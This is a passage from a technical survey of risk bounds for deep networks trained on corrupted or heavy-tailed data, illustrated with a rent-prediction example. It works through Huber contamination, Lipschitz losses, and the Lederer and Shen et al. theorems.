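# Risk bounds for deep learning under adversarial or corrupted training data

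## What a risk bound says and how training data can be wrong

A risk bound is a theorem that gives an upper limit on a trained model's average prediction error on new data, and this limit holds with high probability. For a neural network, the limit usually depends on the number of training examples, some measure of the network's size, and assumptions about where the examples came from. The standard assumption is that the training examples are independent draws from the same distribution as the new data.

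Real training sets often break that assumption. Lederer (2020), in *Risk Bounds for Robust Deep Learning*, points to automated collection and to convenience samples, which are data not gathered for the task at hand. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, add deliberate attacks. Developers take data from web scraping, open datasets and outside vendors, and an attacker can plant examples in any of these sources. Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, trace the idea of an adversary who corrupts a sample to work by Tukey, Huber and Hampel between 1960 and 1971.

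### Risk, excess risk and the network

Take a housing office that wants to predict the monthly rent of a flat from ten features (floor area, age, distance to the centre and so on), each rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. It has records of n = 10,000 flats. Write X for the features and Y for the rent in hundreds of euros, and suppose that

$$Y = f_0(X) + \xi,$$

where $f_0$ gives the expected rent for each set of features and the noise $\xi$ averages zero whatever the features are. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, a survey, use this regression model throughout.

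The risk of a predictor f is its expected loss on a new flat. With squared loss,

$$R(f) = E\big[(Y - f(X))^2\big], \qquad \hat R_n(f) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (Y_i - f(X_i))^2 .$$

The office does not know the distribution of flats, so it cannot compute $R$. It can instead compute $\hat R_n$, the average loss on its own records. The empirical risk minimiser is the function in a given class with the smallest $\hat R_n$.

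Even $f_0$ has positive risk, since rents vary for reasons outside the ten features. Theorems therefore often bound the excess risk, which is the risk of the trained predictor minus that of the best predictor in some comparison class. If that class contains $f_0$, the cross term in the expanded square has mean zero, so the excess risk equals $E[(f(X)-f_0(X))^2]$. If the noise has variance 4, a network with risk 4.5 has excess risk 0.5, so its root-mean-square distance from the true expected rent is about 0.7, or 70 euros.

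A feedforward ReLU network alternates affine maps with the function $\rho(t)=\max\{0,t\}$, applied to each coordinate:

$$f_\theta(x) = A_{L-1}\,\rho\big(A_{L-2}\cdots\rho(A_0x+b_0)\cdots + b_{L-2}\big) + b_{L-1}.$$

Here θ is the set of all weights and biases, L is the number of affine maps, and the width W is the size of the largest hidden layer. The class $\mathcal F$ contains every function such a network can represent, usually with a cap on the size of the weights. With d inputs and all hidden layers of width W, the network has $(L-2)W^2 + LW + Wd + 1$ parameters. For L = 4, W = 100 and the ten rental features, this gives 21,401 parameters, about twice the number of flats.

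### Three sources of error

Let $\hat f$ be the network that training actually produces. Jiao and colleagues bound its excess risk by a sum:

$$R(\hat f)-R(f_0) \le \underbrace{\inf_{f\in\mathcal F}R(f)-R(f_0)}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{2\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}|R(f)-\hat R_n(f)|}_{\text{statistical}} + \underbrace{\hat R_n(\hat f)-\inf_{f\in\mathcal F}\hat R_n(f)}_{\text{optimisation}} .$$

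The approximation error is the error of the best network in the class. The statistical error comes from judging networks on 10,000 flats instead of the whole market. The factor 2 appears because the proof switches between risk and average training loss twice, first from risk to training loss for the trained network, then from training loss back to risk for the network it is compared with. The optimisation error is the training loss that a better algorithm could have removed.

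Most theorems, including Lederer's, assume that the optimisation error is zero. They describe the empirical risk minimiser but not how to find it. This omission matters for networks because the training loss is not convex in the weights, so an algorithm may converge to weights whose loss is well above the minimum. Lederer's theorem also compares the minimiser with a network in the class, so the approximation error is part of that network's risk and does not appear as a separate term.

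The capacity of the class enters through the statistical error. A very flexible class will contain some function that fits the sample by luck, and Rademacher complexity measures how easily that happens. Attach a fair coin flip $\sigma_i = \pm1$ to each training input and see how well the best function in the class can correlate with the flips:

$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_n(\mathcal F) = E_\sigma \sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i f(x_i).$$

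A class with a single function scores 0, and a class of ±1-valued functions that can produce every sign pattern on the sample scores 1. A class of 1,000 functions with values between −1 and 1 scores at most $\sqrt{2\ln(1000)/10000}\approx 0.037$ on 10,000 examples. For ReLU networks on inputs between 0 and 1, Jiao and colleagues give the bound $2K\sqrt{L+2+\ln(d+1)}/\sqrt n$, where K caps the product of the layers' weight norms. For the rental network, this bound is about 0.058K, roughly 6% of the largest output that the cap allows. The network's width does not appear in the bound, so the bound can be useful even when there are more parameters than examples.

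An argument called symmetrisation links Rademacher complexity to risk. It introduces a second, "ghost" sample from the same distribution. Each example is interchangeable with its ghost, so swapping the two on a coin flip doesn't change any probabilities, and these coin flips are the signs in the formula. The expected worst gap between population average and sample average is therefore at most twice the expected Rademacher complexity. The argument requires independent examples from one distribution. If an attacker reads the sample and then alters it, the examples and their ghosts are no longer interchangeable, and a proof needs something extra to handle the altered examples.

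An upper bound also leaves open whether some cleverer method would do better. For that, statisticians use the minimax risk, which Li and Neykov (2026), in *Minimaxity in Robust Nonparametric Regression*, define for corrupted data essentially as

$$\mathcal R_{n,\varepsilon} = \inf_{\hat f}\;\sup_{f_0,\,P_\xi,\,C}\;E\,\big\|\hat f(C(D_n)) - f_0\big\|^2 .$$

Here $D_n$ is the clean sample, $P_\xi$ is the distribution of the noise, C is a corruption that affects at most a fraction ε of the examples, and $\|g\|^2$ is the average of $g(X)^2$ over clean inputs. The quantity is the smallest worst-case error that any method can guarantee, where the worst case is over true functions, noise distributions and corruptions. The minimax rate is how this error depends on n and ε. With clean data and a function of smoothness β (roughly, β bounded derivatives), the rate is $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$. For β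 = 2 and d = 10 features, the rate is $n^{-2/7}$, so halving the error takes about eleven times as many flats. When ε is above zero, part of the error remains however large n becomes.

### One wild response

Suppose five identical flats rent for 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12. The mean and the median are both 10. If a clerk types 1,000 in place of the 12, the mean jumps to 207.6 but the median stays at 10. If the clerk had replaced the 8 instead, the median would have moved to 11, and no single replacement can move it by more than 1. Three corrupted entries out of five could move the median to any value, which is why definitions of corruption usually require the corrupted fraction ε to be below one half.

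The mean and the median both minimise empirical risk over constant functions. The mean minimises squared loss, so a data point's influence on the fit grows in proportion to its error. The median minimises absolute loss, under which an error of 2 has the same influence as an error of 990. A network trained with squared loss is sensitive to outliers for the same reason the mean is, so the obvious first fix is to use a loss that grows at most linearly.

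### Models of corruption, from weakest to strongest

The mildest model is heavy-tailed noise, which involves no adversary. The data are genuine but include occasional huge values, and the theorem assumes less about the noise, for example that $E[\xi\mid X]=0$ and $E[\xi^2\mid X]\le\sigma^2$, but nothing about higher moments. A standard example is Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has a finite variance but an infinite third absolute moment. Among 10,000 rents, such noise produces on average about four errors larger than ten standard deviations, while Gaussian noise would in practice never produce one.

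Random label flips belong to classification. Let the office predict only whether a rent is above (+1) or below (−1) some threshold. van Rooyen and Williamson (2018), in *A Theory of Learning with Corrupted Labels*, describe the corruption by a matrix of probabilities, which in the symmetric case is

$$T=\begin{pmatrix}1-\eta & \eta\\ \eta & 1-\eta\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each label flips with probability η, the flip rate, and the features stay unchanged. Whether a label flips does not depend on the features, so the errors cannot be concentrated on the flats where they would do the most damage. Blanc and Valiant also describe a harsher model, agnostic noise, in which an adversary chooses which labels to change, up to a fixed fraction, but cannot change the features.

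Huber contamination brings in arbitrary examples. The sample consists of independent draws from

$$\bar P = (1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon Q,$$

with P the clean distribution and Q anything at all. Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing*, spell out what the adversary knows: Q may depend on P and on the learning algorithm, but the adversary commits to it before anyone draws the sample. The number of bad examples is then random, and only its mean is fixed, as *Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints* (2023) points out. With ε = 0.01 and 10,000 flats, the count averages 100 and will usually fall between 80 and 120.

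A Huber adversary can add outliers but cannot remove good data, because every kind of flat keeps at least a fraction 1−ε of its original probability. The next stronger model in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) lets the adversary pick any distribution within total variation distance ε of P, meaning that no event's probability differs by more than ε between the two. This adversary could remove penthouses from the data entirely if they make up no more than a fraction ε of the market.

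Under strong contamination the adversary reads the clean sample first. In Li and Neykov's version it also knows the distribution of the features, the noise law and $f_0$ itself, and it may replace whole examples, features and rent together, subject to

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf 1\{(X_i,Y_i)\ne(\tilde X_i,\tilde Y_i)\}\le\lfloor\varepsilon n\rfloor ,$$

where the tildes mark the clean data. For the housing office that means at most 100 flats of the attacker's choice. Such an adversary can imitate one that inspects the data and only adds points, or only deletes them, as *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) observes.

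Keeping training data secret is at best a partial defence. Blanc and Valiant proved that an algorithm which works on n examples against an adversary who commits in advance can also withstand the matching adversary who sees the sample first, if it runs on a random subsample of size n drawn from a much larger sample. The larger sample is of order $n^4$, times further factors for accuracy and for the number of changes open to the adversary. For n = 1,000 that already means a trillion examples, so the result is of little practical use when the dataset is fixed. Some increase in sample size is sometimes unavoidable. Canonne and colleagues found that the adversary who looks first can force a strictly larger sample for testing whether the mean of a Gaussian is zero, although the two adversaries force the same sample size, up to constants, for estimating that mean.

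Norm-bounded perturbation does not fit on this ladder. The attacker may move every input, but only from x to some x′ with $\|x'-x\|_p\le r$: ε counts examples, and r measures distance. Applied to training inputs whose labels stay correct, this is one form of what Zhao and colleagues describe as clean-label poisoning. The attacker there sees the training examples and perhaps the training method. Applied to new inputs, it gives the adversarial risk that Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, study,

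$$E\sup_{x'\in A(X)}|\hat f(x')-f_0(X)|^q ,$$

with A(X) the set of permitted substitutes for X. That attacker faces a finished network and sees the new input, though not the response.

Training-time corruption changes the examples the network learns from, so it changes the network and can affect every later prediction. Test-time perturbation alters a new input but leaves the network unchanged. Peng and Yang caution that minimax results for poisoned training data may not apply to test-time perturbation.

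### Clean risk or corrupted risk

Before relying on a bound for corrupted data, we need to know which distribution its risk refers to. The clean risk is the risk on the uncorrupted distribution, regardless of the training data, while the corrupted risk is the risk on the distribution that produced the training sample.

Lederer assumes that the new example follows the same distribution as the training examples. If that distribution includes corruption, the theorem bounds the error on future data with the same corruption. Li and Neykov train on corrupted data but measure error on clean inputs against the true function, and van Rooyen and Williamson also target the clean distribution. The distinction between clean and corrupted risk disappears with heavy-tailed noise, because the extreme values are part of the real distribution. Corrupted risk can also be the right target when a faulty sensor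 will remain faulty after deployment, but it usually isn't when an adversary has tampered with the training data.

The gap between excess risk on the corrupted and clean distributions can be large. Suppose every flat has expected rent 10 and a Huber adversary with ε = 0.01 sets 1% of the recorded rents to 1,000. The constant prediction that minimises squared loss on the corrupted distribution is 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 19.9. Its excess risk among constants is zero on that distribution, so it satisfies any bound on that quantity, but its excess risk on the clean distribution is 9.9², about 98. The correct prediction, 10, has the same excess risk of about 98 on the corrupted distribution. Under absolute loss, the best constant for the corrupted data is the median, which moves only from 10 to about 10.01 if the clean rents have Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1.

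In some settings a bound on one risk does yield a bound on the other. If the loss always lies between 0 and 1, the definition of Huber contamination gives

$$\text{clean excess risk}\le\frac{\text{corrupted excess risk}+\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon},$$

so 1% contamination costs about one percentage point. For symmetric label flips the relation is exact: the error rate on flipped labels equals η + (1−2η) times the clean error rate. A classifier that is wrong on 10% of clean labels is wrong on 26% of labels with η = 0.2, and whenever η is below one half the same classifier comes out best on both counts. Unbounded losses such as squared loss allow no general conversion of this kind, as the figure of 98 shows.

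### Average error and error on a chosen input

Zhao and colleagues sort poisoning attacks by goal. An untargeted attack tries to degrade overall performance. Risk, whether on clean or corrupted data, is an average, so a bound on clean risk addresses this kind of attack directly. A targeted attack aims at particular inputs, and a backdoor attack makes the network misbehave only on inputs that contain a chosen trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image.

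A low average error does not rule out the last two. If some type of flat makes up 0.1% of the market, the whole excess risk of 0.5 in the earlier example could fall on that type. The mean squared error there would be 500, and the network's predictions would miss by about 2,200 euros on flats that rent for around 1,000. For one specific flat with continuous features, the bound allows an error of any size, because a single point has probability zero. Inputs with a trigger may hardly occur in the clean distribution, so a network can satisfy a very small bound on clean risk and still fail on every one of them. Ruling that out requires a guarantee about the individual prediction, such as a poisoning certificate, which is computed for one dataset and one training procedure.

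## Losses that grow at most linearly

Absolute loss kept the median near 10 when the clerk typed 1,000, and networks can borrow the same protection. Write r = Y − f(X) for the residual. A loss ℓ is Lipschitz with constant λ if

$$|\ell(a)-\ell(b)|\le\lambda|a-b|\quad\text{for all } a,b .$$

Squared loss fails this condition because its slope keeps growing with the residual. Lederer proves risk bounds for networks trained with any Lipschitz loss that is zero at r = 0. The loss may be non-convex and may have kinks. The table gives the four main examples, with squared loss for comparison. The last column shows how much the clerk's error, a residual of 990, adds to the training loss.

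| Loss | ℓ(r) | λ | Loss at r = 990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | $r^2/2$ | none | 490,050 |
| Absolute | $\lvert r\rvert$ | 1 | 990 |
| Huber | $r^2/2$ up to $\lvert r\rvert=\tau$, then $\tau\lvert r\rvert-\tau^2/2$ | τ | 1,331 |
| Cauchy | $\ln(1+\kappa^2r^2)$ | κ | 13.8 |
| Tukey | $\frac{m^2}{6}\big[1-(1-r^2/m^2)^3\big]$ up to $\lvert r\rvert=m$, then $m^2/6$ | $16m/(25\sqrt5)$ | 3.7 |

*Robust Nonparametric Regression with Deep Neural Networks*, by Shen, Jiao and colleagues, gives the constant for Tukey's loss and the settings used in the last column (τ = 1.345, κ = 1, m = 4.685). With those settings, Huber's and Tukey's losses have almost the same Lipschitz constant (1.35 and 1.34), but they treat outliers very differently because Tukey's loss is flat beyond m. Tukey's loss never exceeds m²/6, so older theorems for bounded losses already cover it after rescaling, although Lederer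 lists it among the unbounded losses. The theorems that follow leave the choice of τ open.

### A risk bound for unbounded losses

Fix a comparison network f\* in the class $\mathcal F$. Any member will do, but it helps to think of the best one. Lederer's general bound uses two new quantities:

$$s_\xi=\sqrt{E[(Y-f^*(X))^2]},\qquad s_{\mathcal F}=\sqrt{E\Big[\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}|f(X)-f^*(X)|^2\Big]} .$$

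The first is the size of the noise. The second, the envelope size, measures how far networks in the class can stray from f\*. The bound also contains $\mathfrak R_n$, the expected Rademacher complexity of the class, here with the absolute value of the correlation. With probability at least 1 − t, the risk of a network f satisfies

$$E\,\ell(Y-f(X))\le\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(Y_i-f(X_i))+16\lambda\,\mathfrak R_n+236\,\lambda\,\frac{s_{\mathcal F}+s_\xi}{\sqrt n\,t}.$$

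The proof establishes this for all networks in the class at once, which matters because the trained network depends on the sample. The trained network has a training loss no higher than that of f\*, so its risk exceeds the risk of f\* by at most the last two terms plus the chance error in the training loss of f\*.

The proof starts from z, the largest gap between risk and average training loss over all networks in the class, so every network's risk is at most its average training loss plus z. Lederer splits z into 2E[z] and the remainder z − 2E[z] and treats them separately.

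Symmetrisation, the ghost-sample argument, shows that 2E[z] is at most four times the Rademacher complexity of the losses ℓ(Y − f(X)). The contraction inequality then replaces the losses with the residuals Y − f(X). This multiplies the bound by λ, because ℓ is λ-Lipschitz, and by another factor of 2 because of the absolute value, so 2E[z] is at most 8λ times the complexity of the residuals. Each residual is the noise Y − f\*(X) plus f\*(X) − f(X). A sum of n noise terms with random signs has typical size √n·s_ξ, so after division by n the noise contributes at most 8λs_ξ/√n. The terms f\*(X) and f(X) contribute at most $8\lambda\mathfrak R_n$ each, because f\* also belongs to the network class.

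For the remainder, proofs for losses between 0 and 1 use McDiarmid's inequality. Changing one example then moves z by at most 1/n, and it follows that z exceeds its mean by more than $\sqrt{\ln(1/t)/(2n)}$ with probability at most t. With an unbounded loss, one mistyped rent can move z by any amount, and the argument collapses. Lederer replaces it with a concentration inequality for heavy-tailed data, proved with van de Geer in 2014, that needs only a second moment. The variable in question is the largest deviation of any network's loss from its mean at a single example, and the Lipschitz condition keeps its root mean square below 3λ(s_𝓕 + s_ξ). The result is

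$$P\big(z-2E[z]\ge v\big)\le\frac{228\,\lambda\,(s_{\mathcal F}+s_\xi)}{\sqrt n\,v}.$$

Setting the right side equal to t and solving for v puts t in the denominator outside the square root. Adding the 8 from the noise term to 228 gives 236.

### How large the bound is

For absolute loss with a million examples, t = 0.05 and s_𝓕 + s_ξ = 2, the last term is 236 × 2/(1000 × 0.05) = 9.44. This is worse than the bound available without any data, since by the triangle inequality every network in the class has expected absolute loss at most s_ξ + s_𝓕 = 2.

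A different loss or smaller noise does not help either, because the trivial limit and the last term both scale with λ(s_𝓕 + s_ξ). The last term drops below the trivial limit only when √n exceeds 236/t, which at t = 0.05 means more than 22 million examples. Lederer did not try to optimise the constants, so the result is better read as a description of how the error scales.

The last term also grows quickly as the failure probability $t$ shrinks. Reducing $t$ from 5% to 0.5% multiplies it by ten, whereas the McDiarmid term would grow by a third. Heavy tails normally worsen the dependence on $t$, but even Chebyshev's inequality, applied to one fixed network, gives $1/\sqrt{nt}$ instead of $1/(\sqrt n\,t)$.

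Much of the cost comes from bounding the risk itself when the excess risk would do. In the excess risk most of the noise cancels, since the Lipschitz condition gives

$$\big|\ell(Y-f(X))-\ell(Y-f^*(X))\big|\le\lambda\,|f(X)-f^*(X)| ,$$

and the right side does not contain Y. If the features are bounded and the weights are capped, the right side has a finite maximum λΔ, where Δ is the largest possible disagreement between f and f\*. McDiarmid's inequality works again, and with probability at least 1 − t the excess risk over f\* is at most

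$$2\lambda\,\mathfrak R_n+2\lambda\Delta\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/t)}{2n}} ,$$

with no condition on the moments of the noise. So the heavy-tailed inequality earns its place mainly when the inputs are unbounded.

### Depth and weight norms

For networks, Lederer considers ReLU networks without biases, with L weight matrices whose Frobenius norms (the root of the sum of squared entries) are at most b. This constraint stands in for weight decay, the standard practice of penalising large weights. With $s_X=\sqrt{E\|X\|_2^2}$ for the size of the inputs, the theorem states that for t below one half, with probability at least 1 − t,

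$$E\,\ell(Y-\hat f(X))\le E\,\ell(Y-f^*(X))+a\lambda\,\frac{b^{L}L\,s_X+s_\xi}{\sqrt n\,t},$$

where a is an unspecified numerical constant. The proof inserts two facts into the general bound. A theorem of Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir gives a Rademacher complexity of at most $3b^L\sqrt L\,s_X/\sqrt n$, and a Lipschitz property of networks gives an envelope size of order $b^LL\,s_X$.

If b is at most 1, the bound grows at most linearly with depth. If b = 2, the factor $b^L$ is 16 for four layers and 1,024 for ten. Neither the width nor the number of features appears in the formula, but both can increase the bound through the norms. With ten times as many features of the same size, s_X is about three times larger. ReLU layers of width W are commonly initialised with weight variance 2/W, so a square layer with W = 100 starts with a Frobenius norm of about 14. If b is set to that value, $b^L$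 is about 40,000 for four layers.

For the rental network, suppose the ten features are uniform between 0 and 1, so s_X is about 1.83, and the noise has standard deviation 2, or 200 euros. A cap of b = 1 is too tight, because such a network could output at most 3.2 and typical rents are around 10. With b = 2, absolute loss and a million flats, the explicit constants in the proof bound the excess risk by roughly 3,400, or 340,000 euros a month, at 95% confidence. The cancellation argument, with the same Rademacher bound and Δ ≈ 101, gives about 0.6, or 60 euros. With the office's actual 10,000 flats it gives 600 euros, which is on the scale of a rent but still too loose to be useful.

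Lederer also states a second form of the theorem for "n large enough", in which the risk is at most

$$1.1\,\lambda s_\xi+a\lambda\,b^LL\,s_X\sqrt{\ln(n)/n}.$$

The failure probability no longer appears in the formula, but the condition on n now depends on it. If a is the same constant in both forms, the second follows from the first only when $\sqrt{\ln n}$ is at least 1/t, which at t = 0.05 requires more than $10^{173}$ examples.

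### Flawed inputs

Lederer illustrates the theorem with measurements that sometimes go wrong. Each of the d features independently comes from a corrupting distribution with probability c, and otherwise from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ². Second moments average across the two cases, so

$$s_X=\sqrt{d\big((1-c)\sigma^2+c\,E[x_{\rm cor}^2]\big)} .$$

The printed version of the example averages the square roots instead, as $(1-c)\sqrt d\,\sigma+c\sqrt{d\,E[x_{\rm cor}^2]}$, which is never larger and can be much smaller. The uncorrupted case is also printed as c = 1, but should be c = 0.

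The difference matters when the corruption is rare but extreme. Take ten features, σ = 1, c = 0.01 and log-normal corruption with parameters 0 and γ² = 4, for which $E[x_{\rm cor}^2]=e^{8}$, about 2,981. Clean inputs have s_X = 3.2. With corruption, s_X is 17.5 by the correct formula but only 4.9 by the printed one. To offset the larger s_X in the network bound, the office would need about 31 times as many flats, compared with 2.4 times under the printed formula. The correction doesn't change the example's main conclusion that if $c\,E[x_{\rm cor}^2]$ is at most σ², corruption increases s_X by a factor of at most √2 and the rate in n stays the same.

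The example also assumes that the noise Y − f\*(X) has a bounded second moment when X is the flawed record. But rents depend on the real floor area, not the mistyped one, so even the best network has to predict from wrong entries. With c = 0.01 and ten features, nearly 10% of flats have at least one wrong entry. The risk of f\* therefore rises, and the theorem guarantees only a risk close to that higher value. This is why Lederer can claim effective learning "whatever the fraction of corrupted data is" without contradicting common sense.

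Corrupted responses affect the bound through s_ξ. If a Huber adversary sets 1% of rents to 1,000, s_ξ rises from 2 to about 99, and if it sets them to a million, s_ξ rises to about 100,000. The theorem therefore covers contamination only to the extent that the corrupting distribution has modest second moments. The cancellation argument removes s_ξ only from the excess risk on the corrupted distribution. Neither the theorem nor the cancellation argument covers strong contamination.

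### Fewer moments and imperfect networks

Lederer remarks, without giving details, that the second-moment condition could be relaxed to slightly more than a first moment, at a slower rate. Shen and colleagues use such a condition, assuming that the response has a finite p-th moment for some p > 1. They also drop the assumption that the comparison network is good. They target the function f\* that minimises the risk over all functions, whether or not a network can represent it. For absolute loss, f\* is the conditional median of the response, which equals the expected rent when the noise is symmetric but can differ from it when the noise is skewed.

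They cap the network's output at a level B and measure capacity by the number of parameters S and the number of hidden layers D. In expectation over samples, they state, the excess risk is at most

$$C\lambda B\,\frac{S\,D\,\ln(S)\ln(n)}{n^{1-1/p}}+18\lambda\sqrt d\;\omega\big((NM)^{-2/d}\big),$$

for networks with 12M + 14 hidden layers and width about 12N when N is large. The modulus of continuity ω(r) is the most that f\* can change when its input moves by a distance r. The first term is the statistical error and the second the approximation error, and larger networks trade one for the other.

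A bound that counts parameters loses the main advantage of weight norms. For the rental network, with 21,401 parameters and three hidden layers, the fraction in the first term is about 59,000 at n = 10,000 and p = 2. The theorem also requires the pseudo-dimension, a capacity measure of order S·D·ln S, to be at most 2n. A network with more parameters than examples will generally violate this condition.

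Shen and colleagues stress that their approximation error carries a factor √d where earlier results had factors exponential in d. But d also appears in the exponent of the error, which therefore shrinks slowly as the network grows when d is large. If f\* changes by at most θ per unit of distance, a constant function approximates it to within θ√d/2 on the unit cube. The theorem's approximation error, before multiplying by λ, is 18θ√d·(NM)^(−2/d). This is smaller than the constant function's error bound only when NM exceeds $6^d$, which is about 60 million for ten features.

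Balancing the two terms gives a rate of

$$n^{-(1-\frac1p)\frac{\beta}{d+\beta}}$$

for a target of Hölder smoothness β, which in the case β = 1 means bounded slope. With p = 2, β = 1 and d = 10 the exponent is 1/22, so halving the bound takes about four million times as many flats. If the risk also grows at most quadratically near its minimum, a small approximation error costs less, the exponent becomes 1/12, and the factor falls to 4,096.

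Low-dimensional structure in the inputs can help more. Photographs with thousands of pixels may all lie near a low-dimensional manifold, a much smaller family of images. Shen and colleagues show that d in the exponent can then shrink to a number of order $d_{\mathcal M}\ln(d/\delta)/\delta^2$, where $d_{\mathcal M}$ is the manifold's dimension and δ, between 0 and 1, controls how much a projection may distort distances. The data may lie slightly off the manifold, but the permitted distance shrinks as the network grows. With only ten rental features, the gain is small because the factor $\ln(d/\delta)/\delta^2$ easily offsets the reduction from d to $d_{\mathcal M}$.

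The rates the paper claims for p > 2 need caution. The proof relies on the claim that the largest gap between risk and training loss in the class shrinks like $n^{-(1-1/p)}$, up to logarithms, which is faster than $n^{-1/2}$ when p > 2. But for a single fixed network, that gap is the error of a sample mean, which shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$ by the central limit theorem, however many moments exist. The faster rates would therefore need a different argument.

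### What happened in simulations

Shen and colleagues also trained networks with five hidden layers of 256 units on simulated data, using each loss in turn. The table shows results for one target, a step function called Blocks, with 512 training examples. Each entry is the excess risk under absolute loss on new data with the same noise, averaged over ten repetitions. In the mixture, 20% of the errors have standard deviation 100 and the rest have standard deviation 1.

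| Training loss | Gaussian noise | Student t, 2 degrees of freedom | Cauchy noise | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 0.95 | 1.05 | 3.32 | 5.59 |
| Absolute | 1.15 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Huber | 1.05 | 1.04 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| Cauchy | 1.72 | 1.70 | 1.32 | 1.25 |
| Tukey | 7.96 | 8.44 | 7.05 | 6.75 |

The mixture barely changes the error of absolute and Huber loss, but it multiplies the error of squared loss by almost six. With Gaussian noise, squared loss has a slightly lower error, though the gap is well within the spread between repetitions. Cauchy noise has no finite mean, so it does not satisfy the moment conditions of either theorem. The good results under Cauchy noise are consistent with the cancellation argument, which does not require finite moments.

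Tukey's loss does badly in every setting, even with Gaussian noise, which the theorems do not predict. A likely reason is that the loss is flat for residuals beyond m, so examples that start out far from the network's prediction contribute no gradient and training can stall. The Gaussian results support this explanation. Measured by Tukey's loss, the network trained on it has excess risk 1.32, compared with 0.60 for the network trained on squared loss. A network close to the minimum of Tukey's loss should not do so much worse. Lederer notes that the theory extends easily to approximate minimisers but does not apply to local minima, and that limitation seems to explain the poor results here.

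### Dependent observations

Rents recorded month after month are not independent draws. Kengne and Wade (2024), in *Robust deep learning from weakly dependent data*, extend the theory to stationary time series with Lipschitz losses and a finite p-th moment, p > 1. One of their settings is strong mixing, in which the dependence between observations j steps apart fades at least as fast as a multiple of $\exp(-cj^\gamma)$. Up to logarithms, their rate has the same form as that of Shen and colleagues, with n replaced by an effective sample size

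$$n_{\rm eff}=\Big\lfloor n\Big/\big\lceil(8n/c)^{1/(\gamma+1)}\big\rceil\Big\rfloor .$$

The discount can be severe. With c = γ = 1, 10,000 observations count as 35 and a million count as 353.

In the proof, the factor 1 − 1/p comes from truncating the response at $n_{\rm eff}^{1/p}$. Because the loss is Lipschitz, truncation changes the risk by at most λ times the expected amount cut off, and the moment condition makes that amount of order $n_{\rm eff}^{-(1-1/p)}$. The losses on the truncated data have known bounds, so a version of Bernstein's inequality for dependent data can control the rest.

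That last step has a gap in the May 2024 version. To get the fast rate, Kengne and Wade bound the variance of the excess loss by a multiple of its mean. This would follow if the excess loss were never negative, but only its average is guaranteed to be non-negative. For example, if f\* predicts 10, another network predicts 12 and the flat rents for 13, the other network's excess absolute loss on that flat is −2. The stated rate needs an additional assumption or a different argument. The paper also lists Cauchy noise among the cases covered, although Cauchy noise violates its moment condition.

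A second theorem uses a weaker notion of dependence, based on covariances between Lipschitz functions of the past and the future. For some classical autoregressive models and a very smooth target, the rate is close to $n^{-(1-1/p)/3}$, or $n^{-1/6}$ with two moments. Kengne and Wade tested two nonlinear autoregressive models with series of 250 to 1,000 observations, repeating each experiment 100 times. Training with absolute or Huber loss gave better predictions than training with squared loss under both Gaussian and heavy-tailed Student t noise, and the advantage was larger under Student t noise.

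## Heavy-tailed noise and the choice of the Huber threshold

The Huber loss is Lipschitz for every threshold τ, so the bounds of Lederer and of Shen and colleagues apply to it. But those bounds are on the risk under the Huber loss, while the housing office wants the expected rent $f_0$, and how close a network gets to $f_0$ depends on τ. Fan, Gu and Zhou (2022) worked out this dependence in *How do noise tails impact on deep ReLU networks?* and proved upper and lower bounds that match up to logarithmic factors.

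Error here means the L2 error $\|\hat f-f_0\|_2$, the root-mean-square distance between the predicted and expected rent. The examples are independent, and the noise satisfies $E[\xi\mid X]=0$ and $E[|\xi|^p\mid X]\le v_p$ for some p ≥ 2. Both $f_0$ and the network's output are bounded in absolute value by M, but the weights need not be bounded.

### Four sources of error

Take networks of width W with L layers and write V = (WL)²/n, roughly the capacity of the class per training example. Up to constants and logarithms, the L2 error is at most

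$$\inf_{f\in\mathcal F}\|f-f_0\|_2+\frac{v_p}{\tau^{p-1}}+\sqrt{V\min\{\tau,V^{-1/p}\}}+\delta_{\rm opt}.$$

The first term is the approximation error. The last term accounts for imperfect training, adding $\delta_{\rm opt}$ to the bound when the network's training loss is within $\delta_{\rm opt}^2$ of the minimum.

The second term is the Huberisation bias. The slope of the Huber loss is the residual clipped at ±τ, and with skewed noise the clipping removes more from one side than the other. Suppose 95% of flats rent for 100 euros less than $f_0$ and 5% rent for 1,900 euros more, so the noise averages zero. With τ = 5 (500 euros), the prediction that minimises expected Huber loss is 74 euros too low. With τ = 10 it is 47 euros too low, and with τ = 19 the bias disappears. In general, clipping changes only noise values with $|\xi|>\tau$, and for those $|\xi|\le|\xi|^p/\tau^{p-1}$, so the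 average change is at most $v_p/\tau^{p-1}$. The bias is at most four times this amount.

The third term is the statistical error. A network that is close to $f_0$ on average can still be far from it at a few training points. If its output moves a fixed distance towards an outlier, the loss at that point falls by order τ, and a network of this size can do this at about (WL)² points. This lowers the average training loss by about τV. Being at L2 distance r from $f_0$ raises the expected loss by about r², so minimizing the training loss does not reliably rule out networks at distances up to √(τV).

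Once τ exceeds about $V^{-1/p}$, the statistical error stays at $V^{(1-1/p)/2}$, the same as for least squares. The (WL)² largest of the n noise values average at most about $V^{-1/p}$, so raising τ further barely increases the noise the network can fit.

The theorem also requires τ to be at least the larger of 4M and $2(2v_p)^{1/p}$. If the office caps predictions at 1,500 euros, M = 15 and τ must be at least 60, or 6,000 euros. Subtracting the average rent from the data before training would reduce M and therefore this lower limit.

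### The best threshold

A larger τ reduces the bias and increases the statistical error. Setting the two equal, with $v_p$ treated as a constant, gives

$$\tau^{1-p}=\sqrt{V\tau}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \tau=V^{-1/(2p-1)},$$

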